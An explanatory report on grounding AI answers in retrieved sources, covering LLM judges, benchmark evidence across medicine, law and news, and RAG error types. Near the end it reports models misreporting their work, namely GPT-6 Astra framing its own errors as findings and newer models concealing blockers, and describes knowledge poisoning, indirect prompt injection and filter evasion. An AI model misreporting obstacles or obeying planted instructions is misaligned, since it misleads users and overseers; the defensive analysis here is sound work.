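Language models do most of the judging in these tests. This looks circular, because if a model judges its own answers poorly, there seems to be little reason to trust a second model to judge them.

Checking an answer against a source is easier for a model than judging it from memory. To judge from memory whether Washington landlords have 30 days to return a deposit, a model needs to have learned the current rule, even though many web pages give 14 or 21 days. To judge whether a particular passage supports "30 days", it only has to read the passage. A person with no knowledge of Washington law could do the same, so a deployer can measure how often the model is wrong by comparing its judgments with a person's.

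Foo and colleagues found that their judge, GPT-4.1, made only four mistakes in 338 responses when deciding whether GPT-4o had declined to answer. It was less reliable at comparing answers with a reference answer, agreeing with the human labels on 86% of 206 answers. That figure somewhat overstates its reliability, because people had rated 157 of the answers mostly incorrect, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them 76% of the time. GPT-4.1 also failed 12 of the 49 answers that people found acceptable.

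The researchers then tried a Gemini model as a checker, with web search but no reference answers. It passed 59% of the mostly incorrect answers, marked 20% as uncertain and caught only 21%. About two-thirds of the answers it passed were mostly incorrect, so its approval was not useful. Its warnings were useful because it was nearly always right when it marked an answer false.

This comparison is imperfect because the two checkers were different models, and the researchers scored the second against GPT-4.1's labels, which contain errors. But the gap is large, and it fits the argument. A checker that searches the web has to find the right page before it can judge anything, and giving it the right text removes that step.

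The argument is weaker when no text can settle the question. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026, found that small changes to the setup could produce very different verdicts. A deployer should therefore ask the judge a narrow question, such as whether passage 1 supports a claim, rather than whether the answer is good.

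### False alarms and missed errors

Narrow questions still produce mistakes. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, three models answered 532 questions about Canadian case law, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the documents supported each claim. It found support for 71–80% of the claims, depending on the setup. The researchers then examined samples of 25 claims it rejected.

About 60% of the judge's rejections were mistakes when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers from documents it had retrieved, compared with about 42% when Gemma wrote them from documents that legal experts had selected. Most of the mistaken rejections involved introductory sentences, conclusions or statements that connected several documents. Each sample had only 25 claims, so the true rate for the Gemini answers could plausibly be from about 40% to nearly 80%.

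The percentage also depends on how strictly one reads the source. In one case, the answer stated that courts consider a significant reduction in hours when deciding whether someone had just cause to leave a job. The judge rejected this because the document discussed significant changes to wages, not hours. The researchers counted the rejection as a mistake, but a careful lawyer might side with the judge, since a rule about wages doesn't obviously extend to hours.

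False alarms can be a serious problem for a deployer that requires support for every claim. The judge rejected about 23% of the claims in Gemini's answers, so if 60% of those rejections were wrong, about 14% of all claims were false alarms. If the mistakes were independent, an answer with ten claims would then have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. These answers were long legal discussions, and a short reply about a deposit should be much less likely to contain one. Still, it makes sense to exclude greetings and restatements of the question before scoring.

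The judge also caught errors that a hurried reader could miss. One answer softened "shall not" to "may not", and another presented a minority opinion as binding law.

Missed errors matter more to users than false alarms, because unsupported claims that pass the check reach them. The samples from *CanLegalRAGBench* contained only rejected claims, so they can't be used to estimate how often unsupported claims passed. *CanLegalRAGBench* also repeated the evaluation with two other models, whose verdicts on individual claims correlated with Gemini's at 0.68 and 0.73, so the choice of judge makes some difference.

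### Models checking their own work

Using the same model to write and to check is riskier than using a different model for each, because a model that misread a passage while writing may misread it the same way while checking.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, describes a model failing to recognise its own mistake. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

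That was open-ended research, where deciding what a result means is partly a matter of judgment. A model has less room for this kind of mistake when it checks whether a statute contains the words "30 days". Still, a judge from a different developer costs about the same. If the deployer uses one model to both write the output and check it, the check is a form of self-assessment, although the model can see the source.

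### Simpler software and human reviewers

A language model isn't always the best checker. The alternatives make different mistakes, so many deployers will want more than one.

| Checker | Works best on | Typical mistake | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Fixed messages, dates, amounts, section numbers | Fails a correct answer in different words | Almost nothing |
| Entailment classifier | Short claims and short passages | Misses support spread over several passages | Low |
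| Model as judge | Paraphrases and longer passages | Rejects summaries and linking statements | Moderate |
| Human reviewer | Disputed or high-stakes claims | Tires, or disagrees with other reviewers | High |

Exact matching is too crude to grade whole answers. In the trivia test, it did not accept "Hazell" as a match for "James Hazell". But it works well for numbers. Software can confirm that every number in a reply also appears in the cited passage. This would catch a "21 days" that the model recalled from memory, but not the "14 days" in the table, because the outdated text contains that number.

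An entailment classifier is a small model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether one supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. It needs little enough compute to run on every claim, and a deployer can keep it on its own servers. IMDA lists fine-tuned models of this general kind alongside judge models as ways to measure grounding. Training on labels from the right field can make up for small size, at least on some tasks. Evans reports that a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the scientists' ratings, predicted their judgments up to 27% better than leading models. Those ratings were about the quality of ideas, so it is unclear whether a bank or landlord would see a similar gain on its own documents.

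Researchers measure other checkers against human reviewers, but human reviewers are slow. The legal experts in *CanLegalRAGBench* needed two to three hours to write reference answers for a batch of eight questions, or roughly 20 minutes each. Checking the documents that three search methods had retrieved took them more than an hour per question, although the researchers had expected checking to be faster than writing the answers.

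Most deployers therefore can't have people check every answer, so they have them check samples instead. The sample should include claims that the software passed, since those are the ones that reach users. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen claims that passed, the deployer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such claims are unsupported. If they find none in a sample of 30, the deployer can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%.

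## How much grounding reduces factual error

The improvement from retrieving and checking sources depends mostly on how often the search finds the right passage and how well the model would have answered without it.

### A formula for the gain

If r is the chance that the search finds the right passage, then

accuracy = r × A_found + (1 − r) × A_missed

where A_found is the model's accuracy when it has the right passage and A_missed is its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose the search succeeds for 90% of questions, and the model is right 95% of the time with the passage and 30% of the time without it. The system's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, or 88.5%.

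Most of the remaining errors come from failed searches. Out of 1,000 questions, the 100 failed searches produce 70 wrong answers and the 900 successful ones produce 45. A system that declined to answer after every failed search would avoid 70 wrong answers but lose 30 right ones. No system recognises its failed searches perfectly, so the last row of the table adds a system that also declines after one in five successful searches.

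| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Source, always answers | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 88.5% |
| Source, declines on misses | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% | 95% |
| Source, declines on misses and some hits | 68.4% | 3.6% | 28% | 95% |

Measured by accuracy alone, declining on misses looks like a slight step backwards, although it removes more than half of the wrong answers.

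Retrieval can also increase error, because irrelevant passages may mislead a model that would have been right without them. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time from its weights alone, 95% with the right passage and 80% with the wrong ones. If the search succeeds only half the time, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 87.5%. A strong model gains little from the right passage, so retrieval helps it only when the search is reliable.

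### Short factual questions

With search, a model can answer nearly every question correctly on the simplest tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions are faulty. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right without search. Search probably accounts for most of that gap, but not all of it, because the models are different.

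Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks use harder questions. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 questions that the models had to answer from their weights, and on another 1,884 for which every model could use the same search engine. Gemini models graded all the answers against human-checked reference answers. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Right from weights | Right with search | Right from weights, of answers given | Right with search, of answers given |
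|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 77.6% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 77.7% | 64.3% | 85.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 73.2% | 35.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 49.6% | 87.5% |

The two columns use different questions, and the researchers removed easy questions from each set in different ways, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the gain from search. They dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from its weights, which may be why the related Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to gain almost nothing. Still, the five models' scores differ by 60 points without search and by only 20 with it, so search evidently makes up for a lot of missing knowledge.

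FACTS makes one direct comparison of answers with and without search, using questions that take two steps, such as "Where was Yoko Ono's spouse born?" instead of "Where was John Lennon born?" The Gemini models available when the researchers wrote these questions got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The gain was probably small because a mistake at either step makes the final answer wrong.

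### Longer answers with citations

Fan and colleagues asked two models open-ended questions in four fields, with and without web search, and asked two follow-ups to each question. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. GPT-5-mini then searched the web, read the cited sources and judged whether each one existed and supported the claim. The table shows the share of claims that failed this check or, for coding, the share of responses that used nonexistent packages or functions.

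| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The rates without search are so high partly because a model fails the test if it gives a true fact but cites the wrong paper from memory. The table therefore measures grounding more than accuracy. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Search did less to keep the content of claims within what the cited source supported, and 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still went beyond it.

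Each model used its own company's search tool, and neither could open PDF files from the links it found, which matters for research papers. The judge agreed with human reviewers on about 88% of its decisions about content, but this check covered claims from only ten responses. Both models now have successors, and the study found that newer and larger models generally hallucinate less.

### Answers from supplied documents

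Deployers with a curated knowledge base hope it will give better results than having a model search the open web. The FACTS Grounding test approximates the case where the search has already succeeded by giving the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and instructing it to use nothing else. A response passes only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support.

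Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, the newer Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. A single unsupported claim fails a whole response, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score doesn't mean that a quarter of its claims were unsupported. If each claim independently had a 97% chance of being supported, a response with ten claims would pass about 74% of the time.

The two judge models were also stricter than human raters, who passed 79% of the responses in a test set of 320. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 passed 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 77%, so the published scores are probably somewhat too low.

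*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three products on the same documents and questions. Hallucinations appeared in 2 of 15 responses from NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from uploaded files, compared with 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. The researchers attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its explicit citations, but with so few responses the difference could easily be due to chance.

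Neither test includes a version without the documents, and some questions would make no sense without them. For example, nobody could answer "What did the first circuit conclude?" without knowing which text it refers to.

### Medicine

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of the same models with and without a curated source, in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer and put them to five models, with and without passages from the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each response with a reference answer, rated its accuracy from 1 to 5, and flagged it if it contained a hallucination. Claude was not told which responses had used the guideline.

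| Model | Accuracy without guideline | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucination without guideline | Hallucination with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |

The average hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4%. The accuracy gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were small enough to be due to chance, though both models already scored near the top of the scale.

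These results fit the formula well. The search found the right section 92% of the time, and DeepSeek did not hallucinate when given the right section directly. If it hallucinated at its usual 26% rate on the other 8% of questions, the overall rate would be about 2%, which is what the judge found. With only 50 questions, however, 2% is a single response, so the close match is partly luck.

The absolute rates are less certain than the drop. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged only 4% of DeepSeek's unaided responses. The surgeons also rated the later responses, but 98.5% of the time they could tell which ones had used the guideline, even after software had removed the citations, so the team gave their ratings little weight. The judge may share some of the surgeons' bias, because the team had validated it against those ratings. The design also favoured retrieval, because every question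 came from the guideline and the knowledge base therefore always contained an answer.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, found the opposite effect in a more difficult case. They took 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of medical licensing exams, and searched a broad collection of medical texts. Eighteen medical experts judged the passages and the responses. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions got no relevant passage. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that the experts judged factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%.

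The experts also listed the essential facts for each answer. When the search missed one of these facts, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the same facts without a search. Llama therefore did worse with a failed search than with no search, as in the formula's example of a strong model misled by the wrong passages. GPT-4o's rate fell less, from 58.1% without a search to 56.4% with a failed one.

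Kim and colleagues then improved the search by rewriting the queries and filtering out irrelevant passages. They tested nine models on 2,374 exam questions with known answers. Every model did better with the improved search than with the ordinary one, but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, still did no better than they had without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on the exam questions and by 5.0 points on a set of published clinical cases. With the improved search, its accuracy on both sets was still about one point lower than without retrieval.

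Cardiology results also show smaller gains for stronger models. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions, with and without access to 123 guideline and textbook documents. With the documents, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose 32.6 points to 57.5%, partly because it stopped favouring option A. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%. Even without the documents, DeepSeek R1 scored higher than OpenEvidence, a commercial product for clinicians, which got 81.3%. Each model wrote its own search queries, so the gains also reflect how well it could search.

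The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52.15% to 65.57%, but its makers warn that they knew the questions when they chose the documents. A deployer should ask who chose the documents in any such test.

### Law

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) is the best-known test of commercial legal tools. It found that retrieval-based research products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. An earlier study found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Retrieval probably explains much of the difference, but the two studies did not run the same test on the same models.

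Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues, so their results are the closest thing here to an update of that study. Web search helped Opus 4.5 and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2-thinking. Because Fan and colleagues counted claims instead of queries, their rates of 33.0% and 35.6% with search don't show whether general models have caught up with the commercial tools.

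For GPT-5.2, the reasoning setting mattered more than search. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at the highest setting. A deployer who turned on search and raised the reasoning setting at the same time could easily credit search for a drop that came mostly from reasoning.

*Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated legal citations did not consistently decline with newer models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

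Vendors have moved on to larger tasks, and LexisNexis now advertises surveys of the law in all fifty US states that take minutes instead of weeks. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that the company gives few technical details, and calls for rigorous tests of such claims. Until a buyer has results for the current product, the older range of 17% to 33% is a reason to check the product's citations, though it is a poor estimate of the current error rate.

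### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), the largest study of news answers, found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged the answers for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy issues affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The study did not compare these results with answers produced without sources.

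The 20% figure is the closest to a rate of factual error, but it describes consumer products not restricted to a curated collection. The judges worked for news organisations, which have a stake in how assistants use their work. The BBC's own results had improved since its first test earlier in 2025, but they are not directly comparable with the results from all 22 broadcasters. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026.

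Two newer tests by other organisations had more favourable results. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Those summaries draw on web pages, so access to sources was evidently not enough to prevent errors.

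For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and reviewed the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, which a maintained knowledge base should make less common.

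### Whether newer models still need a source

One objection to grounding is that the best models now know enough to make retrieval unnecessary. The evidence largely supports this for established knowledge that many sources repeat. In the medical tests, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with retrieval on exam questions, and DeepSeek R1 gained about one point in cardiology. Fan and colleagues also cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for GPT-5 models without web access, on a test of long answers about well-documented topics. A deployer whose users ask only textbook questions could reasonably leave retrieval out, unless those users need to see sources.

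The objection fails for rare facts. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about works by little-known artists, papers with fewer than 50 citations, and invented works and papers. The models tended to decline when the item was invented and to guess when it was real but obscure. Even Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% of AA-Omniscience wrong when answering from its weights.

A model's memory is also weak on the details of a particular document, such as how strongly a guideline recommends a treatment. The German oral cancer guideline had been public since 2021, and GPT-5 scored well on the subject without it. Yet 28% of its unaided responses contained a hallucination, compared with 4% when it had the relevant passages.

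Better general knowledge does not help a model answer questions about recent or private facts. Kim and colleagues note that benchmarks rarely cover newly updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, although these are the main reasons to use retrieval in medicine. Average scores on public tests therefore understate retrieval's value to a deployer such as a bank or a landlord. For a tenant's account balance, A_missed is close to zero, so accuracy is about r × A_found, or 85.5% with the earlier numbers. The model has almost no chance of guessing the balance, so declining to answer after a failed search loses almost no correct answers.

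Most deployers get a mixture of these questions and can't tell from published averages how much retrieval will help. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the model with and without retrieval on data that represent the intended use. They advise repeating the test whenever the model, the search method, the documents or the use changes, since a source that helped last year's model may make its replacement less accurate.

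## How grounded systems still go wrong

Comparing a system's answers with and without retrieval shows how many are still wrong, but not which part of the system caused the errors. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sorted such errors into 16 types, grouped by the stage that causes them. They built a typical system with little tuning and asked it 3,108 questions in English about fields such as finance, law and medicine. A language model judged 832 of the answers wrong and assigned each to a type. The researchers then changed how the system split its documents and gave the model more passages, which reduced the number of wrong answers to 534.

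| Stage | Types of error | Errors at first | Errors after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Pieces too small; pieces too large; text cut off from its context | 239 | 88 |
| Searching | Relevant passage missed; passages only loosely relevant; right keywords but wrong meaning | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | Relevant passage ranked too low; irrelevant passage ranked too high | 59 | 28 |
| Writing | Failure to decline; fabricated content; memory used instead of the source; incomplete answer; misread passage; answer to a different question; events in the wrong order; wrong number | 272 | 288 |

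These counts are approximate. The researchers also classified 377 errors by hand, and the software matched their choice of stage 58% of the time and their choice of type 40% of the time. They attributed 43% of these errors to the search, while the software attributed 34% to it. The software also assigns an error to the writing stage whenever the model had received enough of the relevant text, so a better search moves some failures into the last row.

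Only 34 of the original 832 errors were fabrications, which Leung and colleagues take as a sign that hallucination gets too much attention. But they use the word narrowly, and the broad definition also includes misread passages and wrong numbers.

The 16 types leave out faulty documents and deliberate attacks. Either can produce a wrong answer even when all four stages work.

### Wrong, outdated and contradictory documents

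Later stages cannot correct a wrong document, so the 14-day deadline from the 2011 deposit statute could pass the grounding check. An outdated statute can also mislead every tenant who asks about deposits, while a misreading may spoil only one answer.

If the knowledge base contains only the old version of a law, the company can't detect the error without comparing its copy with the legislature's. Software can download the legislature's page every night, compute its hash and alert the compliance manager if the hash differs from the stored one. A changed page footer will trigger some alerts, but the manager can dismiss those quickly.

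Contradictions are easier to find because both versions are in the collection. Models can't be trusted to choose the newer one, as the small models in the Vietnamese test showed. An entailment classifier can flag passages that conflict, but it produces many false alarms. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested a filter of this kind, which discarded 42% of genuine passages and took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary desktop processor. The test included passages planted to contradict the genuine ones, so the filter might discard fewer genuine passages in an ordinary collection.

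It makes more sense to run the comparison in advance and send the conflicts to whoever owns the documents. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of staff time, whereas in a live filter it could remove the passage a tenant needs.

### Missed passages and near matches

In Leung and colleagues' first run, the most common error was a search that missed a relevant passage (229 cases). The second most common was a passage that had lost its context when the document was split (207 cases). When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system gave a vague reply about location, climate and topography. The passage with the answer mentioned the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form, but the search ranked it low because it called the Philippines only "the country".

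Questions about two things at once are another common cause of errors. One question was about the financing of two companies, but the system retrieved passages about only one of them. It then described that company's purchase of a film studio as financing.

Retrieving a near match can do more harm than retrieving nothing, because the model can use it to construct a wrong answer. In one case, a system was asked where a company called Retail Emporium was listed. The collection didn't contain this information, but several highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange."

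To reduce these errors, the researchers split the documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, and passed more passages to the model. Cases of lost context fell from 207 to 78, and missed passages fell from 229 to 122. The researchers made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Fabrications rose from 34 to 53, perhaps because the model had more text to misuse.

Retrieving more passages will not help much with near matches. For those, Leung and colleagues recommend training the reranker on "hard negatives", passages that look right but don't answer the question. The mobile home statute would be a good hard negative for the rental company. For questions about two things, Leung and colleagues suggest a separate search for each part, as Datta and colleagues do.

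### Relevant text that does not settle the question

A search can return passages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish this problem from irrelevance, and call context sufficient if a reader could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

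The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be true. The 2011 statute is sufficient context for the deposit question even though it gives the wrong deadline. If the search returns both the 2011 and current texts without dates, they contradict each other and the context is insufficient. A sufficiency test can therefore catch some conflicts between documents, but not an outdated document retrieved on its own.

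Joren and colleagues found that models declined fewer questions when given retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and only 18.6% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is intended, since many of the passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined. The researchers suggest that any supplied text may make a model more confident, whether or not it helps.

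Newer models are probably more reliable at declining to answer, as the low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models suggest. But the test that measured those rates gives models no passages, so it doesn't show whether passages still make a model overconfident.

Leung and colleagues list only 6 failures to decline, but this problem may be more common than that because they count each error under a single type. They list the Retail Emporium answer as a reranking error, for example, although the system should have declined. One of the failures to decline they do list is especially relevant to deployers. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system replied that the company had raised nothing, because the passages covered 2018 without mentioning any fundraising. Similarly, if a tenant asks about late fees and the retrieved part of the lease doesn't mention one, the assistant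 may tell the tenant that there isn't one.

One defence is to have a model judge whether the passages are sufficient before another writes the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The check needs no reference answers, so a deployer can run it on live questions.

Joren and colleagues consider it too blunt to decline whenever the passages are insufficient, because leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. They instead used the model's own confidence and a label for whether the passages were sufficient to predict hallucinations, then withheld the riskiest answers. Compared with using confidence alone, this increased the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models they tested, although the label added nothing for Gemma on a set of multi-step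 questions.

A deployer that promises grounded outputs has good reason to prefer the blunt rule. A model that answers correctly from insufficient passages has usually filled the gap from memory, and has sometimes guessed right on a yes-or-no question. The combined method suits services that can tolerate some unsourced answers, where self-assessment can usefully supplement a judgement about the source.

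### When memory and source disagree

A model may answer from its weights even when the right passage is in the prompt. Leung and colleagues attributed only 4 of the 832 errors to this, and none after their changes. But their questions were about particular companies, court judgments and hospital records that the model had probably never learned about, so it had little to answer from except the passage. The deposit question is riskier, because outdated deadlines are common on the web. The small models that gave old Vietnamese addresses despite having the new ones in the prompt are probably a better guide to that risk.

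A deployer can test for this by altering the source. Joren and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers replaced a name in the supplied text with a wrong one. The rental company could change "30 days" to "37 days" in a test copy of the statute and ask its assistant for the deadline. If the assistant answers 30 days, it isn't relying on the text. In live use, a grounding check should catch an answer from memory that differs from the passage.

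The opposite failure is harder to catch. A model that would have answered correctly on its own may instead repeat an error from a retrieved passage, and the answer passes every grounding check because the passage supports it.

Instructions that reduce one of these failures risk increasing the other. A model told to follow the passages is less likely to repeat an old deadline from its training text, but more likely to repeat an error in a document. A model told to use its own judgement has the reverse problem. The first instruction is better for a curated collection, since the company can correct its documents but not the model's memory. The company could also have the model log any passage that conflicts with what it learned in training. Many of the logged conflicts would be wrong, because they are a form of self-assessment, but a staff member could check each against the official text.

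### Real citations that do not support the claim

Once the search works well, misreading becomes the main problem. Leung and colleagues counted 178 misread passages in the first run and 164 in the second, where misreading was the most common type of error and made up 31% of those remaining. One question asked what sentences a court had given two defendants. The system correctly answered that one got four years, but instead of saying that the other got five, it said that the other had the right to appeal within 30 days.

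If that reply had cited the judgment, the link would have worked and the judgment would have supported the first half. A reader who confirmed the four years might well have stopped checking. Citations to real documents can therefore make a faulty answer more convincing. The problem is common even in strong models, as Fan and colleagues' web search tests showed for claims about research.

A calculation can be wrong even when every number in it comes from the source. When asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more, the system named the right one but gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million, because it had added together two figures from the passages. Leung and colleagues recommend having the model write code for arithmetic, so that software does the calculation.

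For other claims, the best defence is the stricter grounding check, which accepts support only from the cited passage. It also helps to show the supporting sentence beside the claim, since few tenants will read a whole statute to confirm a deadline.

### Gaps that the answer does not mention

An accurate answer can still mislead if the model doesn't disclose a problem it ran into. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests, so this looks like a specific weakness, not a general decline.

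The tests may understate the problem. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the system card, Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may report obstacles more carefully than in ordinary use.

These tests concern models that carry out tasks, but similar situations arise with a knowledge base. Suppose a tenant asks whether the company can charge for carpet cleaning. The assistant searches the statute, then tries to open the lease, but it fails to load. The assistant could answer from the statute alone without mentioning the lease, and every sentence would be grounded. The grounding check would miss the omission because it examines only the claims in the answer.

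OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A deployer can write similar instructions, but it shouldn't rely on them alone. Its software for opening files and running searches can record each failure and add a notice to the reply, whether or not the model's answer discloses the failure. For example, the notice could read, "We could not open your lease, so this answer covers state law only."

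### Planted documents and hidden instructions

All of these failures can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them by getting a document into the knowledge base. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues call this knowledge poisoning in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The attacker writes the document to rank highly for a certain question and includes a false answer to it. If the search returns the document, the model may repeat the false answer with a citation. The attacker doesn't need access to the model.

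A planted document may also contain instructions for the model. The model receives the deployer's instructions and the retrieved passages as one continuous text, and it can't always distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. *RAGSentinel* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection. The harm depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only answers questions might give a tenant a false phone number, while one that can send emails might disclose another tenant's details.

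Either kind of document can affect many people. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can persist across questions and sessions, unlike an attack typed into a single conversation. Planted content can be in an ordinary file, a knowledge graph, or the notes some systems keep from earlier conversations.

Kumar and Sahaym cite an experimental attack that succeeded over 90% of the time when researchers planted five passages for each target question, and later attacks that needed only one. These results are the clearest evidence that models will follow a false source. But the attacks require the ability to add text to the collection. That is realistic for a system that searches the open web, where anyone can publish a page. For a curated collection, it depends on who can add documents.

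### What filters catch

Most published defences are filters that examine each retrieved passage before the model reads it. Edemacu and colleagues propose two filters that look for statistical differences between planted and genuine text, and report that a system using them performs nearly as well as an unattacked one.

Kumar and Sahaym give reasons to doubt such results. They reviewed 21 evaluations of defences and found that at least 8 used planted passages that shared a giveaway feature, a by-product of how researchers had built the test set. A filter can score well by detecting that feature, which a real attacker has no reason to include. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the feature and changed nothing else, one published filter missed 76% of the planted passages, up from 19%. The search still returned 93% of the altered passages for their target questions, so the change had barely weakened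 the attack.

Even a filter that misses 19% of planted passages lets at least one of five through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.81⁵), assuming its misses are independent. At a 76% miss rate, at least one almost certainly gets through.

Filters also block genuine passages, and 12 of the 21 evaluations, including that of Edemacu and colleagues' FilterRAG, didn't report how often. A filter that blocks a tenth of genuine passages might remove the current deposit statute and leave the one for mobile homes, so a deployer needs to know this rate as much as the detection rate.

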